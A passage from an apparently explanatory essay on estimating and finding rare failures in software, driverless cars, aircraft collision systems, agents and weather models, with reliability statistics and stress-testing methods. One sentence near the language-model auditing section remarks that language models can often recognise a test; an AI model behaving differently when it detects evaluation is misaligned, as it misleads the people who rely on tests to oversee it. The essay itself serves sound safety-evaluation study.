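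At a million uses a day, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 means 300 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests can't show that. A system whose failure rate is at the limit has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 uses and a 95% chance in 10,000, by the same formula as for the replayed conversations, $1-(1-p)^N$. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 3 million clean tests. To show that the chance of any failure in $N$ uses is below 1%, testers need about $300N$ clean tests, so covering one year of use would take the equivalent of 300 years without a failure.

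The upper limit is a pessimistic figure, and some people would rather have a best guess. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, derive one with Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief and updates it on the evidence. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, the probability that a system which has run for a time $t_0$ without failing will run for a further time $t$ is

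$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After a model has been used 10,000 times without a failure, there is a 50% chance that it will get through another 10,000 uses without one, and only a 1% chance that it will get through another million. For a 95% chance of no failure, the next stretch of use can be only a nineteenth as long as the test.

### Software for aircraft

Engineers faced this problem long before modern machine learning. A common requirement for critical systems on civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this requirement still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

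Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test such software. If the probability of failure on a 10-hour flight is one in a billion, the average time to the first failure is 10 billion hours, or 1,141,550 years. Running 10 copies at once cuts this to about 114,000 years, and 10,000 copies to 114 years.

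Fixing bugs doesn't shorten the wait enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as programmers removed the first six bugs. If this trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard once programmers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Progress slows because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

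A strong prior belief could make up for a short test, but it needs evidence of its own. After testing a system for 1,000 hours, an observer can claim a 50% chance that it will survive a million hours only if they essentially believed that before the test. A developer's good record provides only modest support. If all ten systems built with a method have succeeded and nothing else is known about the method, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next system an 11 in 12 chance of success.

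### How many miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same statistics to driverless cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by this rate) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

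If deaths occur during testing, the test needs more miles. The standard deviation of a count of $x$ rare events is about $\sqrt{x}$, so measuring a death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires about $(1.96/0.2)^2=96$ deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
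| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Show a 20% improvement, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo's robotaxis have since supplied much of the missing evidence, but they did so while carrying passengers. The company reports that they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It finds that on ordinary streets they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths, than human drivers in the same cities, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

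The figure for serious crashes corresponds to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. With a count of 3, the 95% upper limit on the expected number is only 7.8, so chance can't explain the difference. The figure for all injuries depends partly on a correction for the 32% of human injury crashes that Waymo assumes are never reported to the police. Without the correction, the reduction would be roughly 74%.

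The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison, covering about 50 million driverless miles. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* gives the reduction in injury crashes as 81%. The overall crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

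The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated also fell by 82%. Empty seats therefore probably explain only a small part of the improvement.

Waymo's 271 million miles are too few to show whether its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance. Arizona Daily Star's *Data* describes one death in a crash involving a Waymo, in September 2025, when a motorcyclist hit the back of the car, fell into the road and was struck by another vehicle. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have one death or none about 21% of the time. Counting that death, the 95% upper limit on Waymo's rate is about 1.7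 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate. The national rate is only a rough comparison because it includes freeways, country roads and motorcycles.

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to make a statistical claim about deaths. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Philip Koopman, a researcher on self-driving safety, puts the distance needed at a billion miles. Kalra and Paddock's formula gives a similar figure, 1.1 billion miles, for a fleet with half the death rate of human drivers, although the formula is less accurate when it predicts so few deaths.

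Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Human drivers had caused all of these crashes, so reconstructing them can't reveal a kind of crash that only a machine would cause.

| Claim | Evidence by mid-2026 | Supported? |
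|---|---|---|
| Waymo has fewer injury crashes than human drivers on ordinary streets in its cities | 82% fewer in its own figures, 81% fewer in the IIHS study | Yes |
| It has fewer crashes there with serious injury or death | About 3, against 58 expected | Yes |
| It has fewer deaths | At least 1, against roughly 3 expected | Not yet |
| It is safer on freeways | Few miles, and a pause in service from May 2026 | Not yet |
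| It is safer in snow | No appreciable snowfall in its cities | No |
| Other companies' robotaxis are safer than human drivers | No comparable mileage, because companies need not publish it | No |

### When one loss outweighs the rest

The rule of three treats all failures alike. When some failures do far more harm than others, the average loss is harder to estimate. Suppose a system makes a $10 mistake once in 100 uses and a $10 million mistake once in a million. The small mistakes cost an average of 10 cents per use and the large ones $10, so the true average loss is $10.10 per use.

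A tester who runs 10,000 tests has a 99% chance of never seeing the large mistake, and would then estimate a loss of about 10 cents per use, roughly a hundredth of the true figure. In the other 1% of cases, the mistake usually appears once, and the estimate is about $1,000, roughly a hundred times too high. The average of many testers' estimates would be right, but almost every individual estimate would be badly wrong.

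The rule of three can limit the expected cost of a large mistake only if the tester knows the most it could cost. If that maximum is $10 million, and 10,000 tests produce no such mistake, the limit is 3 in 10,000 times $10 million, or $3,000 per use. Without a known maximum, the tests set no limit on the expected cost.

Losses from floods, wars and financial crises often have no obvious maximum. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when very large values are common enough for a few of them to dominate the total. In a standard example, the Pareto distribution, the chance of a loss greater than $x$ is $x^{-\alpha}$ for $x\ge 1$. If $\alpha=1.1$, the average loss is 11. One loss in 10,000 exceeds about 4,300, and losses above that level account for 43% of the average. A typical sample of 10,000 losses contains about one loss that large. Losses above the level that one in a million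 exceeds still account for 28% of the average. If $\alpha$ is 1 or less, the true average is infinite, and the sample average tends to keep rising no matter how long the test runs.

(Importance sampling, which draws rare cases more often than they occur, and extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample, can reduce the number of tests needed, but both rely on further assumptions.)

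### Failures that come together

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, and a large test set may contain few independent tests. For example, a tester might write 100 sentence templates and fill in each one 100 ways. If all the versions of a template pass or fail together, the 10,000 sentences count as only 100 tests. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 3% instead of 0.03%, which at a million uses a day means up to 30,000 daily failures instead of 300.

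Failures in use can cluster too. An average of 300 failures a day could mean 300 every day, or 30,000 on one day in a hundred. A test on an ordinary day would miss the second pattern, and 30,000 failures in one day can overwhelm the people who deal with them. Cars that run the same software can fail together, as when a power cut in San Francisco stranded many of Waymo's cars at once.

Dependence also weakens the usual remedy for unreliable parts, which is to install several and let them vote. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program, written by separate teams, each of which fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, at least two fail together about 3 times in a trillion runs, or about once in 90 million hours at one run per second. If they do not, the chance of failure could be as high as 1% per hour. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe,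 John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

Separate teams can make the same mistake, but their versions may fail together even without a shared mistake. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is hard, and each of two versions fails on a random half of the hard inputs and on nothing else. Each version then fails once in 2,000 inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in 4 million inputs, but they actually do so once in 4,000.

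Testing can't easily show that versions fail independently, because joint failures are rare. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours on average, a 100-year test has only about an 8% chance of observing a joint failure.

### When the inputs or the system change

A random sample of real use covers even strange inputs, in proportion to how often they occur. The rule of three therefore allows for inputs that nobody thought of, as long as the pattern of use stays the same. After a distribution shift, it no longer does. If a share $s$ of future uses is of a kind absent from the tests, the overall failure rate is

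$$p_{\text{use}}=(1-s)\,p_{\text{old}}+s\,p_{\text{new}}.$$

Clean tests limit $p_{\text{old}}$ but not $p_{\text{new}}$. If 1% of uses are new and the system fails on a tenth of them, a million uses a day would produce 1,000 additional failures, more than three times the 300 that the tests allowed for. More tests of the old kind would not change the 1,000.

The same applies to miles. Waymo has driven most of its miles in places with fairly good driving conditions, according to Koopman. The company suspended its service in San Antonio after one of its cars ended up on a flooded road, and its freeway service, which it paused in May 2026, had trouble with construction sites. Millions of miles on dry city streets provide little evidence of how the cars will handle flooded roads or freeway construction.

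The system can also change. Waymo combines the crashes of all its software releases because each release alone has too few miles. The total is good evidence about the fleet's record so far but weaker evidence about the newest release. Littlewood and Strigini note that a faulty repair can make a program worse by any amount, so after a change, only a long run without failure can restore full confidence. In practice, developers assume that most updates are small improvements and check them with other tests. This is reasonable, but the mileage alone can't confirm that the updates are improvements.

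### Proof instead of sampling

The main reply to the arithmetic above is that developers should prove a system safe rather than sample its behaviour, because a mathematical proof can cover every input in a set, including those too rare to turn up in any sample. Proof has worked for some conventional software. Littlewood and Strigini thought in 1993 that proof did not give near-complete assurance for any practical software problem, but in 2009 an Australian team finished a computer-checked proof that seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires.

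For a neural network that classifies pictures, a typical proof concerns one picture $x_0$ and all the pictures close to it. Let $f_c(x)$ be the network's score for the correct class $c$ and $f_j(x)$ its score for another class $j$. The verifier, a program that searches for the proof, tries to show that

$$f_c(x)-f_j(x)>0\quad\text{for every } j\neq c \text{ and every } x \text{ with } \|x-x_0\|_\infty\le\varepsilon.$$

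The condition on the right means that no pixel value differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 pixel values. If each can move by up to 8 brightness levels in either direction, the set contains up to $17^{3072}$ pictures, a number with 3,780 digits. A proof covers every picture in the set, which is far too large to test one by one.

One way to build the proof is to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. One unit computes $a=\max(0,x_1+x_2)$, which is between 0.8 and 1.2. Another computes $b=\max(0,x_1-x_2)$, which is between 0 and 0.2. If the correct class leads by $a-2b$, its lead is at least $0.8-2\times0.2=0.4$, so the answer can't change anywhere in these ranges. The true minimum lead is 0.6, but the method gives a lower figure because it combines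 the smallest $a$ with the largest $b$, which never occur together.

In a deep network, this slack builds up from layer to layer until the ranges are too wide to prove anything. Verifiers then split the problem into cases, according to whether each unit outputs zero or a positive number. With $k$ undecided units, there can be $2^k$ cases. Good verifiers rule out most of them early, but in the worst case the running time of every known exact method grows exponentially with the size of the network.

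In 2017 the verifier Reluplex proved several safety properties of networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 artificial neurons. By 2025 verifiers could handle some image classifiers with more than 100 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, but only for very small changes to a picture. These methods do not extend to the largest language models of 2026, which have thousands of times as many parameters. Faster verifiers would not be enough for language models, because nobody has a formula that separates harmful replies from harmless ones.

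Even with a perfect verifier, testers would still need to sample. If it certified the neighbourhoods of 10,000 random test pictures, then by the rule of three, up to 3 in 10,000 future pictures could still lie in neighbourhoods it could not certify. An operator can run the verifier on each new picture and reject those that fail, but, as with invariance tests, a stable answer can still be wrong.

Littlewood and Strigini's deeper objection is that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may leave something out. The ACAS Xu networks receive five numbers describing the distance, directions and speeds of the user's aircraft and one other, so a proof for every value of those numbers does not cover an encounter with two other aircraft. Someone has to specify in advance which situations a proof covers, just as someone has to choose the tests, so both can miss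 an unforeseen event. Engineers could prove that a car stops for any depth of floodwater up to half a metre, but only if they had thought to include floodwater in the description.

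## Finding and building the inputs that break a model

Random tests seldom hit a rare failure, so testers also search for failures or build inputs that are likely to cause them. The simplest way is to ask someone who knows the field. An aviation specialist describes an awkward encounter between two planes, and an engineer sets it up in a simulator to see whether the software handles it. The specialist can also name a few quantities, such as speed and angle of approach, and have a computer run every combination. Three quantities with ten values each take 1,000 runs, but ten quantities take 10 billion, so trying every combination works only for simple scenarios. A larger weakness is that people tend to write scenarios like the ones they have lived through, as banks did before the financial crisis.

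### Starting from the disaster

In a reverse stress test, the tester chooses a disastrous loss $L^*$ and then looks for scenarios $s$ whose loss $L(s)$ is at least $L^*$.

In 2026 the ECB, the euro area's central bank, ran a test of this kind, telling each bank to invent a geopolitical crisis that would lower its core capital ratio by 3 percentage points. For a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, that means losing about €3 billion. ABBL, the Luxembourg bankers' association, reports that 110 banks took part and often chose military conflicts or disruption to supply chains and energy.

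A bank that has to find a scenario causing a set loss can't make itself look safe by choosing a mild one, but it can choose one so far-fetched that its managers have no reason to act. The popular answers also suggest that working backwards from a loss does not by itself produce surprises, since banks could have thought of war or an energy shortage without a new method. The benefit probably comes from making each bank trace in detail how a crisis would reach its own loans and investments.

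One way to exclude far-fetched scenarios is to look for the most probable one that causes the disaster. Nobody has a reliable probability for a war, but engineers have statistical models of how pilots fly and how pedestrians walk, and a computer can use these models to do the search.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe a search of this kind. At each time step $t$, a search program chooses a disturbance $x_t$, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's turn. The system under test responds, and the simulation moves to its next state. A statistical model supplies $p(x_t\mid s_t)$, a measure of how likely each disturbance is in state $s_t$. The program looks for the route to failure with the highest overall likelihood:

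$$\max_{x_0,x_1,\dots}\ \prod_t p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{such that the run ends in a failure.}$$

If the search ignored how likely each scenario is, it would be easy but useless. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into another car at the last moment, and no software could prevent that crash.

The program learns by reinforcement learning, which means trying things out and repeating what earns a high reward. Its reward at each step is

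$$R=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one}\\ \log p(x_t\mid s_t) & \text{at every step before the end.}\end{cases}$$

$R_E$ is a bonus for causing a failure, and $d$ is the distance by which the run missed one, such as the closest approach of two planes. Most early runs end safely, and the miss distance lets the program distinguish those that nearly failed from those that came nowhere near it. The logarithms of the probabilities add up to the logarithm of their product, so the most likely path to failure gets the highest total. Suppose one crash needs three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each, while another needs two with a probability of 0.9 and one with a probability of 0.0001. The products are 0.001 and 0.000081, and the logarithms add up to −6.9 and −9.4, so the crash with three moderately unlikely disturbances scores higher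 than the one that depends on a single very rare disturbance. The bonus has to be large, because otherwise a likely run with no failure would score higher than a run that ends in one.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another plane comes too close. They could run the software but not read its internal state, so their search chose the random seeds that drive the simulator and could replay any run exactly by reusing its seeds. The search varied the pilots' manoeuvres to find near mid-air collisions, in which two planes come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

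The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 two-plane encounters, after 2,000 simulated runs of each. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none. In one of the 18, the planes crossed in altitude during the five seconds that pilots take to respond to a first instruction. The plane told to climb was by then below the other, and climbed towards it. With three planes, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, all three planes received conflicting messages and then the same climb rate, so they converged without separating vertically. The ACAS X developers already knew of this fault, which is good evidence that the search finds real problems and not only quirks of the simulator.

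The encounters began in positions likely to lead to a near collision, and the search then looked for ways to cause one, so the 18% figure is not a failure rate. A comparison with the older system, TCAS, is more informative about safety. Lee and colleagues ran both systems side by side and searched 2,700 encounters for cases in which only one of them failed. They found 28 routes, from 10 starting encounters, on which only ACAS X failed, and 39 routes, from 22 starting encounters, on which only TCAS failed.

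A simulator's simplifications can hide real failures and produce unrealistic ones. In this simulator, the radar made no errors and pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay, so the search could not find a crash caused by a faulty reading or by a pilot who ignored an instruction. The simulator also left out the early warnings that alert pilots to nearby traffic. Some of the failures began with a sudden dive towards another plane, which real pilots would be even less likely to make after such a warning. Engineers can identify unrealistic failures by replaying suspicious ones and having experts judge them, but finding failures that the simulator cannot produce requires a better simulator. The search found no near collision in 82 encounters, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show that none was possible.

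Researchers have since used the method on other vehicles. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) describes a simulated car approaching a crosswalk, where the search controls how pedestrians speed up and slow down and how much noise there is in the car's sensor readings. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that a neural network found crashes that were more likely to occur than those found by the tree search used for aircraft, and did so more efficiently. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the method to ships.

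### Learning from weaker versions

Adaptive stress testing works best when the tester can measure how close a run came to disaster. If a test shows only whether a run failed, and almost none do, the search has little to guide it. Training any system also produces earlier versions that fail more often, and Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used these to get around the problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*.

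The researchers tested two kinds of agents, which are programs that have learned to act. One had to keep a simulated human body standing, and the other had to drive a simulated car round a track without hitting the walls. During training, they recorded each starting situation, which version of the agent faced it, and whether it failed. They then trained a second network to predict the probability of failure from the situation and the version. To test the finished agent, they drew a batch of ordinary starting situations, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

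| | Random testing | Guided testing |
|---|---|---|
| Standing: runs to first failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Standing: time | 77 hours | 6 minutes, plus 70 to train the predictor |
| Driving: runs to first failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Driving: time | 2.7 hours | 1.1 minutes, plus 5 to train the predictor |

(The figures are medians over five agents of each kind.)

The standing agents had trained for about 300,000 runs. A tester who tried the median agent on another 300,000 random runs would still have about a 7% chance of seeing no failures.

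The trick works if hard situations are hard for every version. Suppose the probability of failure is $g(x)\,h(\theta)$, where $g$ depends on the situation $x$ and $h$ on the version $\theta$. If an early version fails once in 100 runs and the final one once in 100,000, the early version provides 1,000 times as many failures per run for learning $g$. The predictor may badly misjudge $h$, the final version's overall tendency to fail, but this doesn't affect the search, because $h$ is the same for every situation and so doesn't change their ranking.

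If the finished agent fails in a way that no earlier version did, the predictor has no examples of it. Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler method, rerunning the exact situations in which agents had failed during training. This needed 10,000 runs for the median standing agent, but one of the five agents had learned to cope with all of its old situations while still failing in others. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) depends less on old data because it updates its predictors with new results during the test. Given 150,000 test cases in each of three simulated settings, it found failures at a higher rate than random testing.

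Unlike many stress tests, guided testing draws every situation from the same distribution the agent would ordinarily meet, so nobody can dismiss a failure as contrived. Testers who know how much more often they picked risky situations can also correct for it and recover the true failure rate. Weather researchers use a related idea. A team at the University of Chicago ran 50,000 simulations of heatwaves over France and the US Midwest, then got nearly identical results from a guided search with one-hundredth as many.

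The approach can also be applied to systems that don't act in an environment. Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-learning and Data Augmentation for Stress Testing Forecasting Models*, trained a second model to predict from summary statistics of the data, such as its trend, when a forecasting model would make an unusually large error. Large errors were rare, so they created artificial examples by blending known examples of such errors. These give the second model more to learn from, but are unlikely to reveal new kinds of failure.

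Testers can search for questions that a language model answers badly. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes a simulated question-answering system with a planted weakness in chemistry, which was worst at higher levels of education. Auditors that chose each question based on earlier answers detected the weakness far more often than auditors with a fixed plan, though the more adaptive ones needed substantially more answers. Any such search has to account for chance results, because if a tester checks 100 subjects and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about five will look weak even in a system with no weaknesses. The questions also need to resemble real ones, since language models can often recognise a test.

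### Turning Fiona into Sandy

A search picks from inputs that a simulator or dataset can already supply, while gradient descent can build a new one. Engineers normally use gradient descent to train a model. They calculate how a small change in each number inside the model would alter the loss, then move all the numbers slightly in the direction that lowers it. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) kept the model fixed and instead changed its input, the state of the atmosphere at the start of a forecast.

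They began with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in September 2022 and struck Nova Scotia. They wanted a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which in 2012 turned west and devastated the US East Coast. Their forecasting model, NeuralGCM, combines the equations of atmospheric physics with learned corrections, and a computer can trace the effect of every starting value through all of its steps. The loss was

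$$J=(h-g)^2+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{k}(T_k-\bar T_k)^2+\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{k}(z_k^{+}-z_k)^2.$$

The first term favours a deep storm. In it, $h$ is the height at which the air pressure is 1,000 hectopascals (hPa) at a point near Sandy's landfall. A deep storm pushes $h$ far below sea level, and the target $g$ was −1,000 metres, low enough not to limit the storm's depth. The second term penalises differences between the altered starting temperatures $T_k$ and the real ones $\bar T_k$. The third penalises abrupt changes in the pressure pattern during the first hour, from $z_k$ to $z_k^{+}$, which would be a sign of unphysical noise. $N$ is the number of points in the sums, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two penalties.

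After 1,000 rounds of adjustment, the simulated Fiona turned sharply west and reached the mid-Atlantic coast two days into the forecast. Its central pressure was 919 hPa, compared with 940 for the real Sandy and 976 for the unaltered forecast of Fiona. Lower pressure means a stronger storm. Four other hurricanes that had stayed offshore also became Sandy-like storms, with central pressures between 922 and 936 hPa.

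The harder a tester pushes an input, the less plausible it may become, and here the penalty $\alpha$ puts numbers on the trade-off.

| Penalty on changes to the starting state | Lowest pressure of the storm |
|---|---|
| None | 896 hPa |
| Standard | 919 hPa |
| 5 times the standard | 940 hPa |
| 10 times the standard | 950 hPa |
| Infinite (no changes allowed) | 976 hPa |

Hakim and Agrawal say that the choice of penalty is arbitrary, but a tester who finds 919 hPa too unrealistic can raise the penalty fivefold and still get a storm as deep as Sandy. Image testers face the same trade-off. Inácio and colleagues describe GASTeN, a generator that must produce images that look realistic but that a classifier labels with low confidence.

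A small change to the starting state can still be very unlikely. Hakim and Agrawal made 1,000 forecasts with random changes of about the same average size, and none came near the altered Fiona in position or strength. By the rule of three, the chance of getting such a storm is at most 0.3%, but this applies only to random changes of that kind, not to real weather. They also compared the simulation with weather-balloon records. The storm drew much of its strength from a trough of cold air to its west, which cooled to −22°C in the simulation as the storm began to deepen fastest. The record low for that date and hour at Wallops Island, Virginia, is −21°C. The altered weather therefore combines roughly record cold with a hurricane.

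The weather model is the weaker part of the case. Its grid squares are 2.8 degrees wide, roughly 300 kilometres, far too coarse to show the core of a hurricane. The real Fiona had a central pressure of about 930 to 935 hPa over those two days, while the unaltered forecast put it between 976 and 990. When Hakim and Agrawal ran the altered starting state through two finer versions of the model, the storm kept its position to within one coarse grid square but weakened to 927 and then 929 hPa. The similar results are reassuring because each version has its own learned corrections, but the weakening cuts the margin over Sandy from 21 hPa to 11. Even the finest version does not resolve the core. Changes to the surrounding weather mattered more than changes to the hurricane itself, and Hakim and Agrawal warn that the coarse grid could explain this too.

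The output is a complete, hour-by-hour storm that an emergency planner can use to test an evacuation plan, or a researcher can use to test another forecasting model. (Whether such models can predict storms unlike any in their training data is a separate question.) The storm has no probability attached, so an insurer could not use it to set a price.

### Extremes from their statistics

Sometimes people know roughly how often an extreme occurs but have no detailed record of one. A rain gauge may have measured a few enormous downpours in 25 years, while detailed rainfall maps cover only six dry months. A generator trained only on the maps will produce ordinary days. AIhub describes this tendency in image generators in its article on an earlier attempt by Siddharth Bhatia, Arjit Jain and Bryan Hooi to generate extreme samples.

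Chang and Sapsis (2025), in *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning*, add the missing statistics to the training loss. Their model $\phi$ turns a coarse rainfall map $x_i$ into a detailed one that should match the true map $u_i$. Training minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\bigl(\phi(x_i),u_i\bigr)+\lambda\,W_1(\text{peaks of the generated maps},\ \nu_0).$$

The first part is the ordinary loss on the days with detailed maps. In the second, $\nu_0$ is the distribution that the heaviest rainfall on each map should follow, and $W_1$ measures how far the peaks on the generated maps are from it. For two lists of equal length, $W_1$ is the average gap between corresponding values after both lists are sorted. If the model's peaks on four days are 50, 60, 70 and 80 millimetres and the reference peaks are 50, 60, 70 and 200, then $W_1$ is 120/4, or 30 millimetres. A model that missed the 200-millimetre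 storm could still have zero loss in the first part, but not in the second. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two parts.

Chang and Sapsis tried this on daily rainfall over the continental United States from 1999 to 2023. They trained their model on pairs of coarse and detailed maps from the first half-year, plus the statistics of the daily peaks over all 25 years. A model trained on the pairs alone missed the heavy end of the distribution entirely, while theirs matched it closely. However, their model's typical error across the maps as a whole was 8% larger.

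The title of MIT's own account of the work, *Generating scenarios for extreme events, without extreme data* (Chu, 2026), is true of the maps but not of the statistics. In the main experiment, the model had the actual frequency of extreme rain from the full record, which included the extremes it then reproduced, so it only had to work out what such days look like.

It is also unreliable about where the rain falls. In one published example, the model put an extreme downpour on a day that had none. In a toy problem with a single hidden peak, Chang and Sapsis trained 20 copies that differed only in their random starting points, and the copies put the peak in widely different places. Many different maps share the same maximum, so matching the maximum can't identify the right one. Chang and Sapsis therefore treat the results as candidates and suggest generating many, grouping them by location or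 pattern, and testing them with detailed simulations or experiments.

Chu gives the example of a city whose wettest recorded day brought 200 millimetres of rain and whose planners want to see a once-a-century day with 300. The method can generate such a day, but the user has to supply its frequency. A 25-year record has only a 22% chance of containing a given once-a-century event, so the user has to assume a shape for the tail beyond the data. Chang and Sapsis also tried this with a deliberately heavier tail and got heavier storms. They stress that this result doesn't validate the assumption, and that a wrong tail leads directly to storms of the wrong size.

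Researchers have not yet settled whether AI-generated weather in general is physically plausible. Wood and Matthews (2026), in *How can AI tools be used to explore unprecedented future climate*, list this among the open questions, along with how to estimate the probability of rare events in a changing climate.

### Rare examples already on file

Testers can avoid doubts about plausibility by using inputs that really occurred. Large datasets contain odd examples that have little effect on the average score. The difficulty is picking them out by a rule, so that the tester isn't just choosing pictures that make a model look bad. *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems* (Madras and Zemel, 2021) introduces NOOCh, a collection of such test sets built from the extra information that comes with existing datasets.

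If each photograph in a dataset has a list of everything in it, a tester can use the lists to check whether a model recognises cars or merely roads. The tester could select all the photographs that show a car but no road, and all those that show a road but no car. The selected photographs are real, and anyone can repeat the selection. Counting them also shows how common such cases are, at least in that dataset.

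A different rule would select different pictures. Another tester might, for example, define an unusual car picture as one whose whole scene is unlike other car pictures. Madras and Zemel compared several training methods and found that the design of the test could change the conclusions. A claim that a model copes with unusual inputs therefore means little without a definition of "unusual".

Sorting existing data also yields few rare examples. If a combination occurs once in 10,000 photographs, a dataset of 100,000 has about ten. A model that gets all ten right could still fail on up to 26% of such photographs, by the 95% confidence calculation behind the rule of three. Sorting also can't find a gray swan, which by definition is not in the existing data.

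### Staged driving scenes

Driverless-car companies have recorded millions of miles of driving but still lack footage of most of the events they worry about, so they have begun to generate it. In March 2025 the British company Wayve announced GAIA-2, which generates driving video from several camera views at once and can simulate dangerous events such as another car cutting in. Waymo (2026) describes the Waymo World Model, which can simulate events as rare as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant.

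Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional scenes. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, most companies train their simulators only on their own driving data, which limits the simulators to the kinds of situations their cars have encountered. Genie 3 learned from a large, varied collection of video. Waymo then trained it further to produce the camera images and lidar readings its own cars would record. Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. A simulation can start from a real drive and continue into generated scenes. Other generated scenes include a flooded residential area and snow on a palm-lined tropical road.

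A generated flood can look convincing but get details that matter to a car wrong, such as the water's depth or how laser pulses reflect off it. Engineers can check the generator by having it recreate drives the fleet recorded and comparing the readings. They can't do this for a tornado because they have no recording of one. If the software fails in a generated scene, they can examine whether the driving or the simulation was at fault, and perhaps repeat the situation on a test track. A pass is harder to check because no failure prompts them to look for a simulator error that made the scene too easy.

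Not knowing how often a failure would occur matters more for some decisions than for others. An engineer who sees the software drive into deep water can fix the fault without knowing how often streets flood. Waymo's trouble on a flooded road in San Antonio shows that the fault is worth looking for. An engineer who has time to fix only ten of a hundred faults needs at least a rough ranking by probability and harm. A company deciding whether to open a service in a city that floods needs an estimate of how often its cars would meet deep water and fail.

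## Estimating the probability of a failure too rare to see

A search can find a failure without showing how often it would happen. Counting failures in a random sample gives an estimate of the rate, but the relative error is typically about one divided by the square root of the count, or 32% for ten failures. If a failure has a probability of 1 in 100,000, finding ten takes about a million samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) also puts the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of such an event at about a million.

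When a sample contains no failures, the rule of three gives only an upper limit on the failure probability. Four methods can estimate the probability itself from far fewer samples. Importance sampling and multilevel splitting make the rare event common in the sample, then correct the estimate to account for this. Activation extrapolation and extreme value theory infer the tail of a distribution from its ordinary part.

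### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws inputs from a second distribution $q$, under which the failure is common, and weights each one to undo the distortion. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in ordinary use, and let $F(x)$ be 1 if the system fails on $x$ and 0 if it does not. Then

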